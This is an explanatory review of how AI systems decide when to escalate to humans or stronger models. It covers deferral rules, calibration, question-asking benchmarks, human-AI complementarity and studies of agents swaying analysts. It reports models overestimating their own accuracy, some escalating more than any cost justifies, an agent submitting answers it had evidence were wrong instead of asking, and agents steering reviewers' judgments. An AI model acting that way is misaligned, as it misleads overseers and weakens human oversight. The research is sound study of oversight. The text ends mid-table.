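Shaikh's system keeps a running estimate of whether a small model's attempt will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls low enough. It bases the estimate on a signal such as how evenly the small model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it learns how that signal relates to success from past attempts with known outcomes. Choosing a model before the work starts can miss problems that only appear later, while checking at the end wastes the work done on a failed attempt.

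Each new signal multiplies the odds of success by some factor. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed, so the odds start at 1.5 to 1. The model then shows a burst of uncertainty that is three times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. This divides the odds by three, to 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance of success. A second burst lowers them to about 0.17 to 1, or 14%. This calculation treats the bursts as independent evidence. If both come from the same difficult line of code, it counts the same evidence twice, and the true chance is higher than 14%.

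The optimal rule, unlike the simple threshold described earlier, accounts for what waiting one more step may reveal. Shaikh compared the two rules in a simulation with 40 steps per attempt, where the stronger model's accuracy was fixed at 90%.

| Rule | Right | Cost of computing and handovers | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
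| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal rule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple threshold starts at 83%, but every attempt begins with a 60% chance of success, so the rule gives up on 62% of attempts at the first token. The optimal rule gives up during an attempt only if the chance of success falls below a limit that rises from 2% to 8%, then applies a 75% threshold at the end. Both rules beat the stronger model alone partly because the simulation makes that model equally accurate on every case, and Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that margin.

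Bad estimates do more harm than a crude rule. When 30% of failing attempts produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system deferred less often instead of more. Shaikh also proves that, at the simple threshold, bad estimates add a cost per case of at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews and the average gap is 5 percentage points, the added cost is at most one review per case.

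In a first test on real models, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model handed work over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Handing over when the running estimate crossed a fixed threshold gave better results than checking finished answers with the same resources, and the estimate became better at distinguishing success from failure as the work went on. By contrast, in the experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models' stated forecasts were worse at distinguishing the two at the end than at the start. The tasks and models differ, but these results give builders a reason to try learning the estimate from outcomes before relying on an agent's reports of its own progress.

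Shaikh's method hands tasks over to a stronger model. If it handed them to a human instead, the calculation would have to include the time a person needs to understand half-finished work. It would also have to replace the stronger model's 90% accuracy with the reviewer's accuracy on tasks an agent has already begun. Records of people doing the same tasks from the start may not show that accuracy.

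### What the records cost

Collecting human answers on every kind of case, including those the system will end up keeping, takes the most work. An ordinary log of past reviews doesn't supply them because it contains only the cases that somebody chose to send. By the earlier calculation, measuring a 10-point lead to within 10 points takes about 190 cases. A platform with 12 languages and three kinds of violation has 36 groups, so measuring the lead in each group would take 6,840 posts. Reviewing them at a minute per post would take 114 hours, not counting the work of getting independent correct answers. A trained predictor can share information between similar groups and may need fewer posts.

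Two methods reduce the number of human answers required. The first trains the classifier on all the cases with known correct answers and uses the human's answers only to train the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues prove that this can give a better guarantee than training both together on the small human-labelled set, provided that the chosen type of model includes the best possible classifier. They also designed the second method, which picks the cases for the human to label so that the boundary between the cases the human gets right and wrong can be found with as few labels as possible.

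A builder can also use predictions to fill gaps in the records of human decisions. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict where people err, used its predictions to complete the other records, and then trained with the extra-class loss. The resulting system got 96.3% of new images right and classified about half of them without human help. People alone averaged 95.2%, and comparing two predictors achieved 95.1%.

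Records also go out of date when the humans change. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a hospital that installs a pneumonia detector and has to learn the strengths of its own radiologists before the system can defer to them well. The same problem arises when a moderation team hires, retrains or loses a specialist. Deferral can also make records outdated, because reviewers who used to see a mixture of posts may perform differently when they see only the hard ones. Two separate predictors are easier to maintain, since the builder can refit the one for human accuracy and leave the classifier alone. A jointly trained classifier has learned to compensate for the old team's weaknesses, so it may need retraining as well.

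New kinds of task are harder still because the guarantees assume that future cases resemble the training records. A rejector trained on English posts can produce a confident output for a post in a language absent from its training data. A network trained to choose among three labels also can't output a fourth or write a reply to an appeal. For open-ended work, a builder can still predict whether the model's result and the human's would each pass a check, but only after collecting enough results from both.

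Until those records exist, a simpler rule may provide most of the benefit. In the trivia experiment, the external calculation that beat models' own routing did as well with average accuracies as with case-by-case confidence. A builder can start with averages for a few broad groups of cases, send a random sample from every group to reviewers, and train a rejector once the sample shows that human accuracy varies enough between cases to affect the decision to defer.

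## Correcting a model that escalates too little or too much

Suppose two moderation models each judge 75% of posts correctly and each escalate 30% of them. Model A estimates its accuracy at 85%, and would escalate half its posts only if that estimate fell to 75%. Model B correctly estimates its accuracy at 75%, but would escalate half its posts only if that estimate fell to 65%. If a mistake is four times as bad as a review (R = 4) and the reviewer is always right, the threshold should be 75%. The two models therefore need different remedies, because Model A has the right threshold but overestimates its accuracy, while Model B estimates its accuracy correctly but has too low a threshold.

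### Separating the threshold from the self-estimate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju infer both quantities from how often a model escalates. They gave eight models cases from records of human decisions, such as loan applications and hotel bookings. Each prompt included an accuracy figure for cases of that type, which came from a simple statistical model. One prompt, for example, stated that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The language model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The inference takes two steps:

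1. Vary the stated accuracy and fit a line to the escalation rates. The model's threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%.
2. Remove the accuracy figure and measure how often the model escalates. Its self-estimate is the accuracy that gives the same rate on the line.

Model A, for instance, might escalate 80% of posts when the prompt gives an accuracy of 60%, and 20% when the prompt gives 90%. A straight line through these two points reaches 50% escalation at an accuracy of 75%. When the prompt gives no accuracy figure, the model escalates 30% of posts, which is the rate on the line at an accuracy of 85%.

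This method assumes that a stated accuracy affects a model the same way its own belief about its accuracy would. The result also depends on how steeply the escalation rate falls as the stated accuracy rises. If the rate falls by only half a point for each point of accuracy, a 5-point error in the measured rate becomes a 10-point error in the self-estimate. Several models' rates did not fall steadily, so the inferred self-estimates are approximate.

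The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right if the human never made a mistake.

| Model | Threshold | Matching R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

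A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because these prompts stated no costs. But a team that replaced GPT-5-mini with the cheaper GPT-5-nano would move from a threshold that suits R = 2 to one that suits R = 11, even with the same prompt. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold.

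The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. They overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%), but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated theirs on most case types.

A model's escalation pattern on one task may not hold on another. On ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated 68–100% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

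### Stating the cost and letting the model reason

The easiest way to correct a wrong threshold is to tell the model how much worse a mistake is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence stating that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and separately let two of the models reason more. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated a type of case where accuracy was below 75%, or acted on one where it was above.

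| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The gains over the baseline overstate what reasoning adds, because the baseline prompt left out the 4-to-1 ratio and a model could match it only by luck. Among the prompts that stated the ratio, more reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without the ratio, reasoning improved Qwen's predictions but did not help overall, because Qwen also escalated less and acted on too many cases.

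These results help explain two earlier failures. The seven models in the main help-seeking experiment handled costs badly with reasoning turned off. In RiskEval, GPT-5-mini hardly reacted to the penalty for mistakes, but it had to estimate its own accuracy, whereas here the prompt provided an estimate.

Instructions can also change how often an agent asks questions during a long task, but the effect varies greatly between products. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, gave coding agents tasks with essential details missing, along with a tool for asking a simulated human. When told forcefully that it must ask or fail the task, and forbidden to infer missing details from the existing code, OpenAI's Codex solved 53% of tasks within three attempts, up from 7%. The same approach raised Anthropic's Claude Code from 3% to only 12%, and the best wording found for it reached 15%. Claude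 Code responded more to the ban on inference, while Codex responded more to the order to ask. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse, so a builder has to retest the wording whenever the model or the software around it changes.

### Fine-tuning on worked calculations

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that used the accuracy given in the prompt to compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of a review. With an accuracy of 91% and R = 20, for example, acting costs 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 reviews on average, so the model should escalate.

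The training covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model made the right decision on every test case but one, where acting and escalating had the same cost. It also made no mistakes on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing figure, usually a value between 75% and 85%.

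The model learned to apply the rule, but even 84% overstates how well it knows its own accuracy. The thresholds for the six cost ratios are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always assumed it was 80% accurate would act at the two lowest ratios and escalate at the other four, without looking at the case. Many of those decisions would be right, because few types of case have an accuracy below 50% or above 95%. The accuracy a model assumes matters most at R = 4, where the threshold is close to many of the true accuracies, and there the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

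This limits the method's uses. If a builder has a reliable accuracy figure for each type of case, a line of code can apply the rule without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is more useful for an agent that has to make many such decisions during a task, where outside software can't easily intercept each one.

Neither the template nor the escalation threshold it applies accounts for the human reviewer's mistakes. A builder could instead write the comparative rule into the training answers, with the reviewer's accuracy as a second input, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test this.

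### Training the self-estimate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' estimates of their own ability. Before attempting a question, each model chose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, the researchers had each model try each question five times. They labelled a maths question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, but required at least three successes for a multiple-choice science question because the answer is easier to guess.

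Researchers compared two kinds of training on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the label, either alone or after an explanation written by the model itself or by a larger one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, each ending in a choice. A response scored +1 if its choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

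Reinforcement learning can stall at the start. Untrained Qwen models choose to solve almost everything, so all 16 responses to a question get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues therefore began training on questions where a model's responses disagreed. Without this step, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of 490 maths questions.

Training also changes how often a model should delegate, because a model that gets worse at maths should delegate more. Yang and colleagues therefore had each model attempt the test questions again after training, and judged its choices against its new ability. They used *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores for the two choices, so a model can't do well by always making the more common choice. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

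| Training | Maths: macro F1 | Maths: ability kept | Science: macro F1 | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Label only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Own explanation | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Larger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Training on the label alone destroyed most of the model's ability to solve problems, but its choices about when to escalate still matched its earlier ability. Reinforcement learning produced the best choices on maths in all six models and preserved their ability to solve problems. Its lead was smaller on science, where it did worse than fine-tuning on explanations in the largest Qwen model.

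Yang and colleagues tried several gentler forms of supervised fine-tuning on two of the models to see whether any would close the gap with reinforcement learning. Some preserved nearly all of the models' ability, but their best maths scores were 0.73 and 0.75, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison.

An auditor shouldn't judge a model by its escalation rate. After fine-tuning on the larger model's explanations, the 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its choices between solving and escalating were right, less than the 81.8% it would have reached by attempting every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

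#### Transfer to new tasks

The skill partly carried over to other tasks. On an unfamiliar set of maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. Yang and colleagues also tested two models on 722 Python problems after training them only on maths or science. Before training, the models delegated at most two problems, although they solved fewer than 17% of the hard ones. Afterwards, they chose to solve 95–99% of the easy problems and 11–33% of the hard ones. The best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 in the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 in the larger. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, with macro F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.51.

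The models might have learned only which problems are hard for any AI system. To check, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each Python problem. The trained models' choices had a correlation of 0.22–0.32 with their own success when OLMoE's success rate was held constant, but only 0.04–0.09 with OLMoE's success rate when their own success was held constant. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the tests of untrained models gave, though the correlations are modest and a comparison with a model more like the trained ones would be a harder test.

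#### What the labels leave out

Copying this training without changing the labels would produce a system that escalates far too little for most oversight work. A maths question counts as solvable if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts, so a question it gets right one time in five has a 67% chance of being labelled solvable. The reward therefore favours solving a question whenever the chance of success on a single attempt is above about 13%, which is the right threshold only if R is about 1.15. The science labels set the threshold at 50%, which suits R = 2. Requiring all five attempts to succeed would raise it to about 87%. With R = 20 and a perfect reviewer, the threshold should be 95%, and a builder would have to require 13 or 14 successes in a row to reach it.

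Yang and colleagues also describe a reward that avoids this problem. If the model solves a question itself, its reward is its own success rate on that question. If it delegates, its reward is the stronger system's success rate minus a penalty. The model then does best by delegating when the stronger system's success rate exceeds its own by more than the penalty, which is the comparative rule with a larger model in the human's place. Using this reward to train a model to defer to people would require enough human answers to estimate how often reviewers get each type of training case right.

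Sometimes the estimate can be improved more without retraining the model. On science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's choices scored 0.64 after reinforcement learning, while a simple check on whether five of the untrained model's answers agreed scored 0.75, though it needs five full answers per question. For content moderation, Bachar and colleagues trained a separate predictor of the moderation model's mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, escalations fell from 315 under a standard measure of confidence to 227 with the predictor, and the expected cost fell from $122 to $77. The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts because the cost formula double counts. Two of the other models gained little from the predictor on a set that included images.

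### Asking because information is missing

An agent may need to escalate not only when someone else is more likely to be right, but also when a person has a fact that it lacks. Suppose a manager asks an agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, and nothing in the database defines "quick". The manager may be unable to write the query, and a more capable model couldn't determine the definition either. The agent should defer to the manager on the definition by asking how many seconds count as quick, then write the query itself.

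In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test how AI agents ask for help on 300 database and software tasks. People edited each task to include three to five gaps, where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Many of the gaps appear only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated human, which gives the stored answer if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Reference models could solve at most 5% of the tasks without asking, but at least one solved nearly 90% when every gap was filled in.

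The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The first models tested failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and did nothing about it. In 8 of the 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it when it could have asked.

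Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In early December 2026, its leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and GPT-6 Astra at 65, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from asking better questions and how much from doing better work after receiving answers.

#### Rewarding precise questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it gained up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had asked about. They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

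Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that training improved both precision and recall, raising Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model solved a larger share of tasks too. Training on either kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, though these gains were smaller.

This reward encourages asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.55 points in all, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%. The reward doesn't penalize a useful question, however much of the person's time it takes. A builder whose reviewers are busy should deduct points for every question and raise the penalty for irrelevant ones.

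All the training tasks also contained gaps, so the model may have partly learned that there is always something to ask. The rise in precision counts against this being the full explanation. An auditor can test for it by mixing in tasks without gaps and counting the questions the model asks on those.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The self-estimate is sound, but the threshold is wrong | State the cost and allow reasoning, or apply the rule in code |
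| The self-estimate is wrong by a similar amount everywhere | Correct it using past results |
| The self-estimate can't separate good cases from bad | Reinforcement learning on the model's own successes, agreement between several answers, or a separate predictor |
| The model misses gaps in its instructions | Reward precise questions, or tell it when to ask and test the wording |
| The estimate of the human's accuracy is wrong | Records of that human's decisions |

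The wrong remedy can make matters worse. For example, raising GPT-5-mini's threshold to catch more bad decisions about Wikipedia comments would also make it escalate more loan applications, where it already underestimates its own competence.

None of the remedies for the first four faults teaches a model how accurate a particular overseer is. The worked calculations and HiL-Bench both assume that the human is always right. Yang and colleagues' main reward depends only on the model's own success, and Bachar and colleagues' predictor estimates only the moderation model's mistakes. A model could respond perfectly to all this training and still escalate to a reviewer less accurate than itself.

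Mou and Wynn (2026) train a system on one person's reliability, and allow that reliability to change over time, in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. A separate part of the system processes the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers before each decision about whether to defer, so the system can send fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. On image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods for learning to defer. But it needs prompt feedback on whether each human decision was right. In moderation, that feedback may come only after an appeal, when the reviewer is no longer tired.

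## Checking that handing over to the human improves the result

The comparative rule predicts which cases a human would decide better. Checking whether results improve when the human gets those cases takes a separate measurement, because the prediction can be wrong even if it is based on accurate records. For example, people may judge a case differently when they see an AI's answer alongside it.

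Under the formal definition in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a human and an AI achieve *complementarity* when their combined error on a set of cases is lower than either's alone. Suppose reviewers get 80% of posts right, a moderation model gets 90%, and together they get 88% right when the model hands its doubtful cases to the reviewers. That is better than the reviewers alone, but the platform would get more posts right by letting the model decide every case.

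### Cases where people can correct the AI

Deferral can help a human-AI team outperform both the human and the AI working alone only if the human is right on some cases where the AI is wrong and the system can find those cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models both conditions mathematically, using the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors and how well each one's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

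Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people could correct an AI. They gave 3,957 questions to 416 online workers and to two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Many of the questions resemble an overseer's work, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a chatbot is lying. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. The results for Sonnet were:

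| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would reach 78.0%. A router can beat the more accurate party by at most the share of questions that only the other party gets right. Here, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so the most a router could gain over Sonnet alone is 12.7 points.

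People also complemented the models better than the models complemented each other. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. On the test questions, perfect routing between the two models would reach 74.9% accuracy, while perfect routing between a model and people would reach 78.1–79.1%.

Handing over to a human had less room to improve the result in an earlier study by many of the same researchers. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 items that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and the detection of deception. They left one set of factual questions out of the comparison because GPT-5-mini answered almost all of them correctly. On the remaining 952 test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%.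 People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items.

The best way of combining the two reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

### Finding those cases

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. One handed an item to the people when GPT-5-mini's calibrated confidence fell below a threshold, another also required the people to be confident, and a third combined the threshold with a direct comparison of its confidence with theirs. All of them left roughly 93–99% of items with GPT-5-mini. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, and on the deception items its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

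A little algebra shows how well a confidence score has to work. Suppose a system flags a group of cases to hand over. Let w be the share of them that the AI gets wrong, f the share of its wrong answers that the human would fix, and b the share of its right answers that the human would replace with wrong ones. Handing over the whole group changes accuracy by

w × f − (1 − w) × b

This is the human's lead, h − m, on that group. It is positive when w is greater than b/(b + f).

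People fix 37% of Sonnet's wrong answers (f) and spoil 24% of its right ones (b), so handing over a group of cases helps if Sonnet is wrong on more than 39% of them. For GPT-5-mini, f is about 29% and b about 40%, so handing over helps only if the model is wrong on more than 59% of the group, nearly twice its usual error rate of 31%. These thresholds assume that people fix and spoil answers at the same rates on the flagged cases as on the rest.

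That assumption seems to have failed. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident relative to others of the same kind, it was wrong 62% of the time, which is enough to pass the threshold. Yet people got 35.2% of those items right, slightly fewer than GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. The difference is three items and could be chance, but people plainly did worse on these items than on the others, so the low-confidence items were hard for both people and the model. Perfect routing between the two on these items would have reached 53.3% accuracy.

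With Sonnet and Gemini, people had much more to contribute, but routing still didn't improve accuracy on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the routing policy that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Routing helped in some combinations and hurt in others, so a rule that works on one kind of task may not work on another.

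A router might do better if its decisions depended on the type of case. In one set of deception items, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people detected attempts at social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini detected technical threats. On factual questions, people did well when a single search would give the answer, and GPT-5-mini did well when the answer took several linked steps. They identified these patterns after seeing the results, so a builder would need to test them on new cases.

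### Why uncertainty about the other party limits the gain

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that studies typically fail to find complementarity. The paper offers one explanation, that people often don't know how good the AI is at the task in front of them. This explanation applies even to a perfectly rational decision maker.

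Their model has an analyst who estimates some quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, and also sees an AI's estimate. If the analyst knows exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth, the AI's helps whenever it carries any information that the analyst lacks. Now suppose the analyst knows only that the covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between the AI's errors and the analyst's own is at most γ. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together.) Some use of the AI's estimate is then guaranteed to help only if

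γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the analyst's estimates that is noise)

If δ is 0.4, γ is 0.1 and half the variance in the analyst's estimates is noise, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the analyst can safely give the AI some weight. For a better analyst, with 20% noise, the right-hand side is 0.08, and no fixed weight on the AI's estimate is certain to help. So when the human and the AI make similar errors, a gain is guaranteed only if the human is fairly poor at the task. Byun and Wilder describe this as closer to automation than to complementarity. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition always holds.

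Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated in the forecasting and social-science data they examined. Prompts such as an instruction to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

The guarantee covers only improvement over the analyst alone, a lower bar than complementarity. The algebra also works with the parties swapped, so a system that knows its own record but not the reviewer's has the same difficulty deciding how much weight to give the reviewer.

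### Teams that did better than either party

People and AI did achieve complementarity in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*). Teams of up to three people chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the questions the teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer without help, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

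| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One AI teammate, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI teammates on each question | 77.6% |
| Any first answer from players or AI | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

A random teammate is a weak baseline, because the 16 AI systems ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy and a team could learn which to trust. But the final answers were also more accurate than those of the better of the two AI teammates on each question, which no one could have picked reliably in advance. They were even slightly more accurate than perfect routing among the first answers would have been, because discussion sometimes led a team to a right answer that nobody had proposed.

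Both conditions for complementarity held here. The question writers aimed for questions that neither side could easily answer alone, but where each side's strengths covered the other's weaknesses. The players decided whose answer to use, instead of having a confidence score determine it. They kept 98.0% of their correct first answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time when they needed one. Over the tournament, they also got better at picking the right AI when the two AIs disagreed. The AIs' stated confidence was nearly useless for this, and teams that relied on it chose correctly only 52.3% of the time.

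Agreement from an AI could mislead the players, though. When their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, they rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. These results all come from keen experts who got quick feedback and answered questions written for the purpose. They show that complementarity is possible, but not that it will occur in a moderation queue.

### Whether the human still judges independently

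The players had to commit to their own answers before they saw any from an AI. Reviewers often see the AI's verdict first, and an overseer may have worked alongside the AI throughout a task. In either case, their approval is weaker evidence that the decision is right.

A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 measured this influence on professionals. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to use the coding agent Claude Code to estimate the effect of an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. The task included four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the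 time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts therefore probably had no view of their own to defend. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side.

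Asking the analysts about their reasons would not have revealed much of this. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The direct effect of the coin flip on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An overseer who controls only the last decision may therefore be approving a result that the AI's earlier choices largely determined.

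The trial shows that an analyst's agreement with the agent adds little evidence for the agent's choice. Agreement among several analysts may add little too. When the agent had no assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so teams that use the same agent could reach the same conclusion without checking it independently. The trial doesn't show that the analysts made worse decisions, because both options were defensible. The agent may even have improved their analyses. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it.

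The trial was a strong test of influence because the agent had instructions to argue for one side. It used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. A reviewer who knows the subject well and sees only a verdict might be harder to sway.

#### When reviewers stop admitting that they don't know

When a reviewer says "I don't know", the platform can send the case to someone better informed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice made people much less likely to give this answer. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it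 declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The effect was as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many review tools. The share of "don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake, and from 39% to 7% when people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

In another experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people could consult the AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Accuracy fell because the experiment was designed to give advice that was nearly always wrong, and good advice would have raised it. The rise in confidence matters more for deferral. If a rule hands over a case only when the reviewer is confident, like one that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried, it could be relying on confidence that reflects the AI's fluency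 more than the reviewer's knowledge.

#### What overall accuracy conceals

If seeing an AI's answer made people worse at everything, an ordinary accuracy check would reveal it. Shi and colleagues found a less visible change when people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order and without confidence figures:

| Questions | People unaided | People with Sonnet's candidates |
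|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The maximum gain in Sonnet's accuracy from perfect routing fell from 12.7 points to about 7. On unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Letting people choose from a list of candidate answers did not solve the problem. In two of the question sets, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

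These comparisons don't come from a randomised trial, so something other than the candidates may explain part of the difference. The same pattern appeared with a second kind of help, in which Gemini divided the question into parts and answered most of them. People's accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose by 2 percentage points.

Dividing up the task can also leave out the question that matters. When GPT-5-mini split conversations into parts for people to check, the questions were about the content, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested 17 deception items this way, and the combined answers were wrong on all of them.

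### Measuring the human as the system will use them

The human accuracy, h, in the comparative rule depends on what the human sees. In a hypothetical example, a moderation model plans to hand over 200 posts, of which it would judge 120 correctly and 80 wrongly. The table shows how many of these posts the human reviewers get right.

| What reviewers see | Model right (120) | Model wrong (80) | All 200 |
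|---|---|---|---|
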